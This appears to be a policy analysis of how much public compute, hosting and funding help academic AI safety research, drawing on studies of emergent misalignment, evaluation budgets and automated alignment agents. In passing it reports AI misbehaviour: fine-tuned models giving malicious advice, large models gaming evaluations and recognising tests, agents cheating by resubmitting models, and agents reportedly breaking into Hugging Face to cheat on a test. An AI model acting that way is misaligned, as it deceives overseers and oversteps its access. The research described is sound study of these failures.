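Emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow bad habit and then behaves badly in many unrelated ways, is a good test of what researchers can learn from cheap experiments. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave people. About 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned.

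The team also tried a version of the examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, even though the code was just as insecure. The misbehaviour therefore seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions rather than from the code itself.

GPT-4o is proprietary, so the team fine-tuned it through OpenAI's interface and could not examine the resulting model's internals. They found a weaker form of the same effect in an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) then made the effect stronger and easier to study. They fine-tuned models on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine and finance instead of code, and produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

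At sixteen bytes per parameter, training a model of that size takes about 8 GB of memory, which an ordinary gaming GPU has. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could run this experiment without applying for compute. A public allocation becomes useful when a team wants to train hundreds of flawed models or repeat the experiment with much larger models.

Small models also make it easier to study why the effect occurs. Two papers on the subject appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Soligo, Turner and two colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models learn to misbehave in general more readily than in only one area. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Julian Minder and colleagues, compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning.

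Minder and colleagues' result is also a reason for caution when testing detection methods on planted flaws. If narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces, a detector may find the traces instead of the flaw. It would then score well on these tests but miss a flaw that arose gradually during a company's ordinary training.

### When findings do not carry over

Emergent misalignment appears in both GPT-4o and a model with half a billion parameters, so it occurs in models of very different sizes. But differences in its rate can't be attributed to size, because Betley's and Turner's teams used different training examples and model families. A better test would be to train several sizes of one model family on identical examples and ask them the same questions. University hardware could handle most of this work, with public machines needed only for the largest models.

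Other behaviours may not appear in small models at all. The vLLM-Lens developers cite Read and colleagues (2026), who found that GLM-5, a model with about 750 billion parameters, gamed its evaluations, and that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, could tell when it was being tested. They did not find the same behaviour in smaller models.

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, and a researcher who works only with 8-billion-parameter models might never see this problem. One possible remedy, described in another paper on ML Anthology's list, is to change a model's activations so that it acts during a test as it would in ordinary use. Researchers must be able to change the activations of very large models to check whether this works where it matters most.

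NDIF's H200 server has enough memory for either GLM-5 at 8 bits or Kimi K2.5 at 4 bits, but NDIF featured neither model on its home page in June 2026. Adding one of them would probably help safety research more than adding another 70-billion-parameter model.

Findings can fail to carry over even between two copies of the same model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built an automated search for topics that a model refuses to discuss. They first tried it on Tulu 3 8B, whose developers published their safety training data, so the team knew which 36 topics the search should find. It found 30 or 31 of them in 1,000 prompts (the paper gives both figures). Asking the model directly found 28 with fewer prompts.

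The search was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. It uncovered refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which direct questions had missed. The AI company Perplexity had released a version of the model with this censorship supposedly removed, after checking it with a fixed set of questions. Rager and colleagues found no such censorship in Perplexity's version at full precision, but an 8-bit copy began refusing again.

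This strengthens the case for shared hosting at full precision, since many academics can fit only compressed copies on their machines. Most of the team works at Northeastern, as with the belief-tracking study, but that alone is not evidence that they used NDIF. They ran the same search on Claude Haiku 3.5, a proprietary model, through Anthropic's interface, and no public facility could have replaced that access.

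### Why small test budgets understate what models can do

Tests of AI agents are becoming much more expensive. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands, reading the results and trying again. Testers usually limit how many tokens it may use. If the agent reaches the limit before it finishes, they record a failure, even though it might have succeeded with more tokens.

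The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's cybersecurity tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. Some of these tasks took up to 50 million. Testers who stopped at 1 million would have concluded that the models could not do any of these tasks.

The missed tasks tend to be those that take people longer. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Doubling the human time multiplied the tokens needed by roughly 1.6 to 2. An agent needs roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week.

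A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying. AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about twenty hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token limit also changes estimates of progress. AISI calculates the length of cyber task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about two hours to fourteen. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the upward trend for models released over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit. An earlier AISI analysis reached a similar conclusion using a 50 per cent success rate.

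### How much larger budgets help

The size of the effect varies widely between subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments in detail. The main part covers six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and five public benchmarks. Each model made ten separate attempts at every task, and in only half of these did it receive feedback on whether each answer was right.

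| Benchmark | Tasks | Upper end of usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
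| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software results seem to conflict with AISI's shorter account mostly because the two comparisons start from different token budgets. The shorter account reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Published tests of TerminalBench already allow up to 7.3 million tokens, and most of the improvement comes before that point. A university that matches the largest published budgets will therefore miss little of the improvement on software tasks, but it would miss much of it by stopping at 1 million tokens to save money.

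The mathematics result is much less certain than it appears in the table. It is based on only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points equals between one and two problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

The scoring is also generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any was right. That is reasonable for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again, but less so for medical advice, where a patient cannot tell which of several answers to trust. When the team counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

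The right budget for testing a model depends mostly on the purpose of the test. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues that tests with very large budgets reveal little about the everyday work of defending a network, where a security team needs good answers at a price it can afford. It therefore compares models by how much they achieve for a given cost. A normal budget is appropriate when choosing a tool for a security team, but judging whether a well-funded criminal or government could misuse the model requires the largest budget such an attacker might pay for. McFadyen and colleagues want results at both low and high budgets, because low budgets show what attackers with little money could do.

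### What a university would pay

AISI's set of cyber tasks gives an idea of the cost. It contains 71 tasks, and each model had five attempts at each with up to 50 million tokens:

71 tasks × 5 attempts × 50 million tokens = 17.75 billion tokens

If a million tokens cost $1 on average, testing one model would cost at most $17,750, compared with $355 at a limit of 1 million tokens. The actual cost would be lower because a run ends once the model solves the task, but one test could still use up the $16,000 in credits that one of NAIRR's sample applicants requested for a year. OpenAI promised NAIRR $1 million in model credits, partly for safety research, which would pay for about 56 such tests at the maximum cost.

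Earlier estimates of a few thousand dollars for a broad set of behavioural tests therefore apply only to fairly short tasks. For long tasks, a university needs either a large grant or an open-weight model it can run on public machines. At the 14,000 tokens a second that Goodfire reported for Kimi K2 Thinking, one server with eight GPUs would process 17.75 billion tokens in about fifteen days, or 2,800 GPU-hours. Goodfire was collecting activations, and generating text is slower than reading it, so the tests could need several times as many GPU-hours. A full Gateway award from AIRR might still provide enough.

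The six models in AISI's main experiment are proprietary and run on their developers' computers, so a public supercomputer could not have replaced the money. Anthropic also gave AISI a version of Claude Mythos Preview to test, which is access that few universities have. However, academics can use some of the results without repeating the tests. AISI lists as an open question whether testers can predict performance at a large budget from cheaper runs, and statisticians can work on this as well as people who own GPUs. AISI has also released optstop, a free tool for deciding where additional testing is worth its cost.

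### Reinforcement learning beyond academic reach

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scorer rates the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. One difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which steps in a long chain of reasoning helped and which did harm. If training rewards only the final answer, it can reinforce a bad step that happened to lead to a good result. *InT* (2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, addresses this problem by having the model propose corrections to its own reasoning. (These "interventions" are changes to the text of the reasoning, not to activations.)

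The team ran its experiments on DeltaAI, the public machine in Illinois, and on H100s in a university cluster. A Google Cloud research programme also supported the work, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of it through a technical AI safety grant. Public machines can therefore support research on training models to reason, if the models are modest in size.

Some safety questions concern effects that may appear only in very capable models trained on long tasks. For example:

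- Does a model that receives rewards for finishing hard tasks learn to cheat the scorer, and does it cheat more skilfully as it becomes more capable?
- If developers penalise suspicious reasoning, does the model stop misbehaving or merely stop writing about it?
- Does earlier safety training survive months of further training on other goals?

Academics can study simple versions of all three with small models. But a small model that exploits a mistake in a coding exercise is a weak substitute for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The small model lacks the skill to do the same, so researchers cannot tell whether it would if it were able.

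Memory is the first obstacle to working at a larger scale. Training all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 at sixteen bytes each takes about 44,800 GB of memory, or 700 H100s with the usual allowance for overhead. Vista, the largest of NAIRR's newer systems, has 608 GPUs. Isambard-AI has enough GPUs, but a Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would keep 700 of them running for only about fourteen hours.

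The attempts themselves also take a lot of computation. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP for each active parameter, and learning from it takes six more. Suppose each attempt at a task runs to a million tokens. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for any one token, so:

8 × 104 billion × 1 million = 8.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per attempt

An allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours provides about 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, enough for about 17,000 attempts. If the model makes sixteen attempts at each task, it can practise only about a thousand tasks. The real numbers would be lower because GPUs are far less efficient when generating text one token at a time.

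AIRR's largest awards, of up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, were enough to run 700 GPUs for 83 days. A team with such an award could run a meaningful experiment on a very large open-weight model, although the experiment would be small compared with a frontier laboratory's own training. The team would also need a large collection of realistic tasks and engineers who could run reinforcement learning across hundreds of GPUs. The other way to study training at this scale is from inside a company, as METR is doing in its assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

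### How much public computing goes to safety?

Neither NAIRR nor AIRR appears to publish a count of safety projects. Any count, such as one made from NAIRR's published abstracts, would depend heavily on two choices.

One question is which projects to count as safety research. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* could help people monitor models but is not described as safety research. *InT* received a safety grant, but a reader might take it for ordinary work on improving models' reasoning. A useful count would give a low figure for projects whose stated aim is to prevent harm from AI, and a high figure that also includes interpretability, robustness and all kinds of testing.

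The other choice is whether to count projects or computing time, because safety could account for a large share of projects but a tiny share of computing time. If AIRR gave 100 safety groups a full Gateway award in a year, they would use 1 million GPU-hours, or about 2 per cent of what Isambard-AI can supply. A single award of 1.4 million GPU-hours to a fusion project would use almost 3 per cent.

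A count of GPU-hours would also leave out data and software. According to NSF, IBM contributes datasets and benchmarks for testing AI safety and trust, and the US defence research agency DARPA offers open-source tools, some of them for testing resistance to adversarial attacks.

### What would have happened without the facilities?

An acknowledgement shows that researchers used a machine, but not that they needed it. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* had access to three public supercomputers and two companies' services, and *InT* had access to H100s at its team's own university. Without one of these sources, both teams might have moved the work elsewhere, perhaps with a delay or a smaller experiment.

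Many laboratories could afford to run Llama 3.1 405B without NDIF, which weakens the case for NDIF even though, according to NSF, no academic facility offered anything comparable when the project began. At 8 bits, the model fits on eight rented H100s, which together cost about $16 an hour, or $1,600 for a hundred hours. The engineering was probably a greater obstacle than the money, and NNsight removes much of that work even for people who never use NDIF's servers.

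The European trial supports the same conclusion. The team in Ansbach did not use NDIF's hardware but relied on its public software, and Heithoff and colleagues thank Bau and his colleague Emma Bortz for technical advice. Without NDIF, the European service would probably not have existed in that form.

AIRR's lotteries could provide better evidence, but evaluators would need many projects. Suppose 40 per cent of losing applicants publish their planned study within two years, and winning raises this to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, evaluators would need about 97 projects in each group. If one applicant in twenty worked on safety, it would take almost 3,900 lottery entries to fill both groups. London Economics counted only 414 university projects of all kinds.

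Evaluators could avoid this problem by measuring an outcome that every project has, such as the size of the largest model it studied. They could also combine several years of lotteries. NAIRR's rejected applicants are a less useful comparison, because reviewers presumably rejected the weaker proposals, which might have produced less even with computing time. Applicants who narrowly missed approval would be a fairer comparison.

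NDIF offers another possibility, because it adds models at different times. Evaluators could count the papers on a model before and after NDIF starts hosting it, and compare the change with that for a similar model NDIF does not host:

effect = (hosted model after − hosted model before) − (other model after − other model before)

If yearly papers on the hosted model rose from 10 to 30 while papers on the other model rose from 10 to 18, the estimated effect of hosting would be 12 papers a year. Because NNsight works with both models, the comparison would measure the value of the servers separately from that of the library.

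However, NDIF presumably hosts models that researchers already want to study, and those would attract more papers anyway. It could avoid this bias by choosing at random which of several requested models to host first. This would have little downside, since the server cannot hold all the largest models at once and some users have to wait in any case.

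## Is computing power what academic safety research lacks most?

A funder with another million dollars for academic safety research could spend it on shared machines, on people or on access to companies' models. The case for shared machines has four steps:

1. A shortage of computing power holds the research back.
2. Pooled machines cost less than separate purchases.
3. When researchers use the same tools and models, others can repeat their results and build on them more easily.
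4. Early spending therefore brings rising returns, with each extra dollar helping more people than the one before.

Pooling does save money on short experiments with large models, where a few dozen groups can share one copy, but not on projects that keep GPUs busy for days. The other three claims are harder to settle, and the best-known survey on the subject seems to contradict the first.

### What AI researchers said they lacked

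*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that CSET ran in 2022 and first published as *The Main Resource is the Human*. CSET drew up a list of about 31,000 people in the United States. Most had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and the rest worked on AI in industry. From this list, 410 people completed the survey, about two-thirds of them academics, and another 123 answered part of it.

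Respondents chose the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field and rated how important different factors had been to its success. Ninety per cent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important, compared with 52 per cent for "large amounts of compute" and 51 per cent for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy computing power. They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing power.

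The ratings probably exaggerate the difference. Almost every project needs skill, while only some need large amounts of computing power. People also choose projects they can carry out. One respondent picked work that a lack of computing power would not block, and said there were several lifetimes' worth of it. Such a person would report no shortage, even if they would have chosen different questions with better machines. Although 43 per cent had never rejected a project for lack of computing power, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

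The survey is also old, since CSET ran it a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models rose from 2 per cent of those accepted at eight major conferences in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2024. In CSET's survey, the heaviest users of computing power worried most about getting enough of it, and there are probably many more heavy users now. Micah Musser, the survey report's lead author, argued in The Hill that policy should serve the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models", but much of safety research is about those models.

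Even so, people still seem to cost more than GPUs in a typical project. In Hao and colleagues' survey of first authors, the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. Four H100s running for all of that time would cost:

4 GPUs × 123 days × 24 hours × $2 = about $24,000

Four people working half-time for 123 days put in about two-thirds of a person-year of work, which would probably cost more than that at American salaries.

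Extra computing power also does surprisingly little for a paper's influence. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* examined 13,921 language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of the total GPU capability but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of about 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile. But citations are a poor measure of whether a paper makes AI safer, and the comparison leaves out studies that nobody could afford to start.

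There does not appear to be a survey in which safety researchers rank computing power against staff, data and model access. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, but only about obstacles to research with human participants. The main obstacles were time, funding and access to participants. More GPUs would not help a team study how chatbots manipulate people if it could not pay participants.

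CSET's ranking of talent above computing power therefore probably still holds for the average AI researcher. It is a much weaker guide to safety work on the internals of the largest models or on reinforcement learning, where a skilled team without enough GPUs cannot run the experiment.

### Do shared tools help others build on results?

According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, one benefit of a shared service is that a second group can repeat an experiment by sending it to the same model. A service could also record the hardware used for every result, whereas only about half of the language-processing papers from 2025 gave both the type and number of GPUs.

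The European trial ran on NDIF's software, which is the best evidence that later projects can build on this kind of spending. Researchers may also produce too few such tools without dedicated funding, since Hao and colleagues classed only 1.5 per cent of foundation-model papers as work on toolkits or infrastructure.

However, a shared service makes results repeatable only while it keeps the old models and supports the old code. NDIF has already changed the format in which it receives experiments, and every old model it keeps available for replication takes up memory that a newer one could use. Shared hosting may also encourage researchers to study the same few models, and a finding about Llama may not hold for other models.

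### The threshold

The argument from rising returns depends on a funding threshold. Bau wrote in 2024 that hardware and engineering problems put models above about 100 billion parameters out of reach of most academics. Extra money doesn't pay for any experiments on such a model until funding reaches the threshold, but just above it the same amount can serve many groups.

Suppose a server with eight H100s costs $250,000, and researchers want to study a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, which needs four such servers. Suppose also that 57 groups each run 200 ten-second experiments a week, as in the earlier example of sharing.

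| Total spending | H100s | Experiments a week on the full model |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 8 | 0 |
| $500,000 | 16 | 0 |
| $750,000 | 24 | 0 |
| $1 million | 32 | 11,400 |
| $2 million | 64 | 11,400 |

The fourth server makes all 11,400 experiments possible. Spending the second million on another copy of the model only shortens the average wait, which is already about one second.

Real thresholds are less sharp, because a smaller grant can still rent the hardware for a shorter period. At $2 per GPU-hour, $750,000 would rent all 32 GPUs for sixteen months. A 4-bit copy of the model would fit on a single server, if the study can tolerate compression. Renting does not remove the cost of building a service that many people can use safely, but NDIF has already paid much of that cost, so another million dollars would not bring the same jump again.

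A funder can still look for cases where a specific addition of compute would make something new possible. For example, a second H200 server would let NDIF host Kimi K3 at 4 bits, or Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 at the same time. Renting eight H100s for a year costs about $140,000. Eight H200s would cost more, but probably still much less than a million dollars.

### Queues, old machines and missing users

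Above the threshold, each new group adds to the queue. If every group runs 200 ten-second experiments a week, the queueing formula used earlier gives these average waits:

| Groups | Share of time the service is busy | Average wait with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 19% | 1 second |
| 150 | 50% | 5 seconds |
| 270 | 89% | 42 seconds |
| 300 | 99% | 10 minutes |

With 270 groups, a second copy would cut the wait from 42 seconds to about four. So it makes sense to buy it once the queue is long, but buying it at the start would waste money.

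Hardware also ages quickly. The median GPU capability reported in language-processing papers rose almost fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025. Old GPUs can still run old models, but the new open-weight models that safety researchers most want to examine may be too large for them. Five of CSET's respondents doubted that a government facility would stay accessible, supported and up to date. Another would rather pay for thirty or forty years of work by people than three to five years of hardware.

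A facility can also have too few people who know how to use it. With only sixteen groups, the service in the example would be busy about 5 per cent of the time, and more GPUs would not help. Some of CSET's respondents warned that researchers would need technical staff to help move their work to a national machine. NDIF's training programme addresses this problem and may do more to increase use than an extra server would.

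### Salaries, credits and places inside companies

The table below compares what a million dollars would buy, assuming that an engineer or evaluator costs $200,000 a year including overheads.

| Use | Price | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rented H100s | $2 an hour | 500,000 GPU-hours, or fifty full Gateway awards |
| Hosting Llama 3.1 405B on sixteen H100s | $280,000 a year | Three and a half years |
| Research engineers | $200,000 a year | Five years of one engineer's work |
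| Credits for proprietary models | $1 per million tokens | A trillion tokens |
| Evaluators inside a company | $200,000 a year | Two and a half projects with six people for four months each |

Cash grants are popular because researchers can decide how to spend them. When CSET asked which government resources would be useful, 325 people chose grants and 268 chose computing power. One respondent argued that governments are bad at predicting what researchers will need. But a researcher has little reason to spend a grant on something that mostly benefits other groups, such as a well-tested tool for studying large models. Shared facilities can provide resources like this, which individual grants tend not to fund.

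Salaries should come before computing power where nobody has time to use the machines. A group that cannot pay a student to run the experiments cannot use an allocation. If a group's staff are already waiting for GPUs, though, hiring another student would only make the wait longer.

Hiring engineers is less clearly an alternative to funding shared facilities, because a facility needs engineers too. In the Ansbach trial, an engineer could have helped every user by fixing the wasted memory, slow downloads and crashes, without buying any GPUs. Anyone else who runs the same software could also benefit from those fixes. For an existing service, hiring an engineer may well be the best use of the next $200,000.

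Credits are best suited to testing proprietary models. Placements inside companies offer the deepest access, but only if the company agrees. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, suggests that governments encourage companies to waive access costs for poorly funded groups and offer tax incentives to companies that submit models to independent evaluation. It also recommends scholarships and continued use of NAIRR, so it appears to favor combining several kinds of support.

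CSET warns that providing computing time on a large scale could widen existing inequalities, because heavy users are the most eager for more. Giving priority to first-time applicants, as Britain's Gateway scheme does, partly addresses this. A hosted model may help more, since newcomers don't need to know how to run it across several servers.

### Would better facilities speed up capabilities research?

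People can use a public supercomputer to make AI more powerful as easily as to make it safer. Neither NAIRR nor AIRR reserves its machines for safety. Bau also promotes NDIF partly as a way to give application developers the technical capabilities of larger competitors. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast could reasonably object to funding these projects.

One reply is that frontier laboratories hardly need the help, and that academics could not train a rival to the leading models on NAIRR's five newer systems, which have less than 0.1 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

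That reply is incomplete because research that takes little compute can still have serious consequences. A university team might use a small model to find a better way to teach reasoning and publish the method, and a company might then apply it to a model thousands of times larger. Interpretability research also carries some of this risk, since understanding why a model makes mistakes can help developers make it more capable.

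The risk is a reason to choose facilities carefully, but it also applies to salaries and cash grants if the recipients can work on anything. A funder mainly concerned with safety could pay for a cluster that admits only safety projects, as the Center for AI Safety does, or for hosting that is better suited to studying existing models than to training new ones. Neither option removes the risk, but both should produce more safety research per dollar than a general supercomputer.

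### When labour can be bought as computation

CSET's respondents chose between hiring people and buying computing power. AI systems that do research make that choice less clear, because a laboratory can run them on GPUs to do some of the work it would otherwise hire people to do.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an early test in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. After five more days, the agents had closed 97 per cent. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. But when Anthropic applied the agents' best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it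 found no statistically significant improvement.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered a broader set of problems. It matched each of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to jailbreaks, with an open-weight model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Once a separate monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, saw its scores and tried again.

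The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero overall if there was any benchmark it did not improve. The rules banned training on benchmark data and copying answers from a stronger model.

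According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

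The costs were low enough for a university. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent used about $4 an hour of Claude. The calculation below excludes the GPUs used to evaluate the results:

5 agents × 48 hours × $4 = $960 for each failure

1,601 methods × 0.5 hours = about 800 H200-hours of training in all

A single Gateway award could cover the training more than ten times over. A doctoral student with model credits and one good GPU could therefore run a similar study using the team's published code. Unfortunately, anyone could also replace the safety benchmarks with capability tests and use the same code to make models more powerful.

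Cheap agents lower the cost of research for everyone, but they could also make the compute gap matter more. If each agent needs one GPU for its experiments, a full Gateway award would support fewer than five agents for three months, while 1 per cent of OpenAI's chips would support about 17,000. When research depended mainly on human labour, a university with talented students could partly make up for its lack of GPUs. That advantage shrinks if a company can add thousands of capable agents by reallocating chips.

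The August experiments needed unusually little compute because the models were small and the training runs short. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test will take much longer. That would increase the advantage of organisations with the most GPUs.

The results do not show that agents can replace safety researchers in general, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure. Their check for lost abilities was also weak, and would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A monitor also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

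*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a more serious problem. Much alignment research can't be clearly scored, so AI agents could produce convincing work with an error that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers might then trust a dangerous model based on a mistaken finding that it was safe. More GPUs would let agents produce more of this work but wouldn't make it easier to check.

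Anthropic suggests that evaluation could replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues propose that humans choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for methods, and humans refine the results. Universities could do much of the benchmark work with few GPUs, but they would need to pay people who can tell when a model has improved only on the test.
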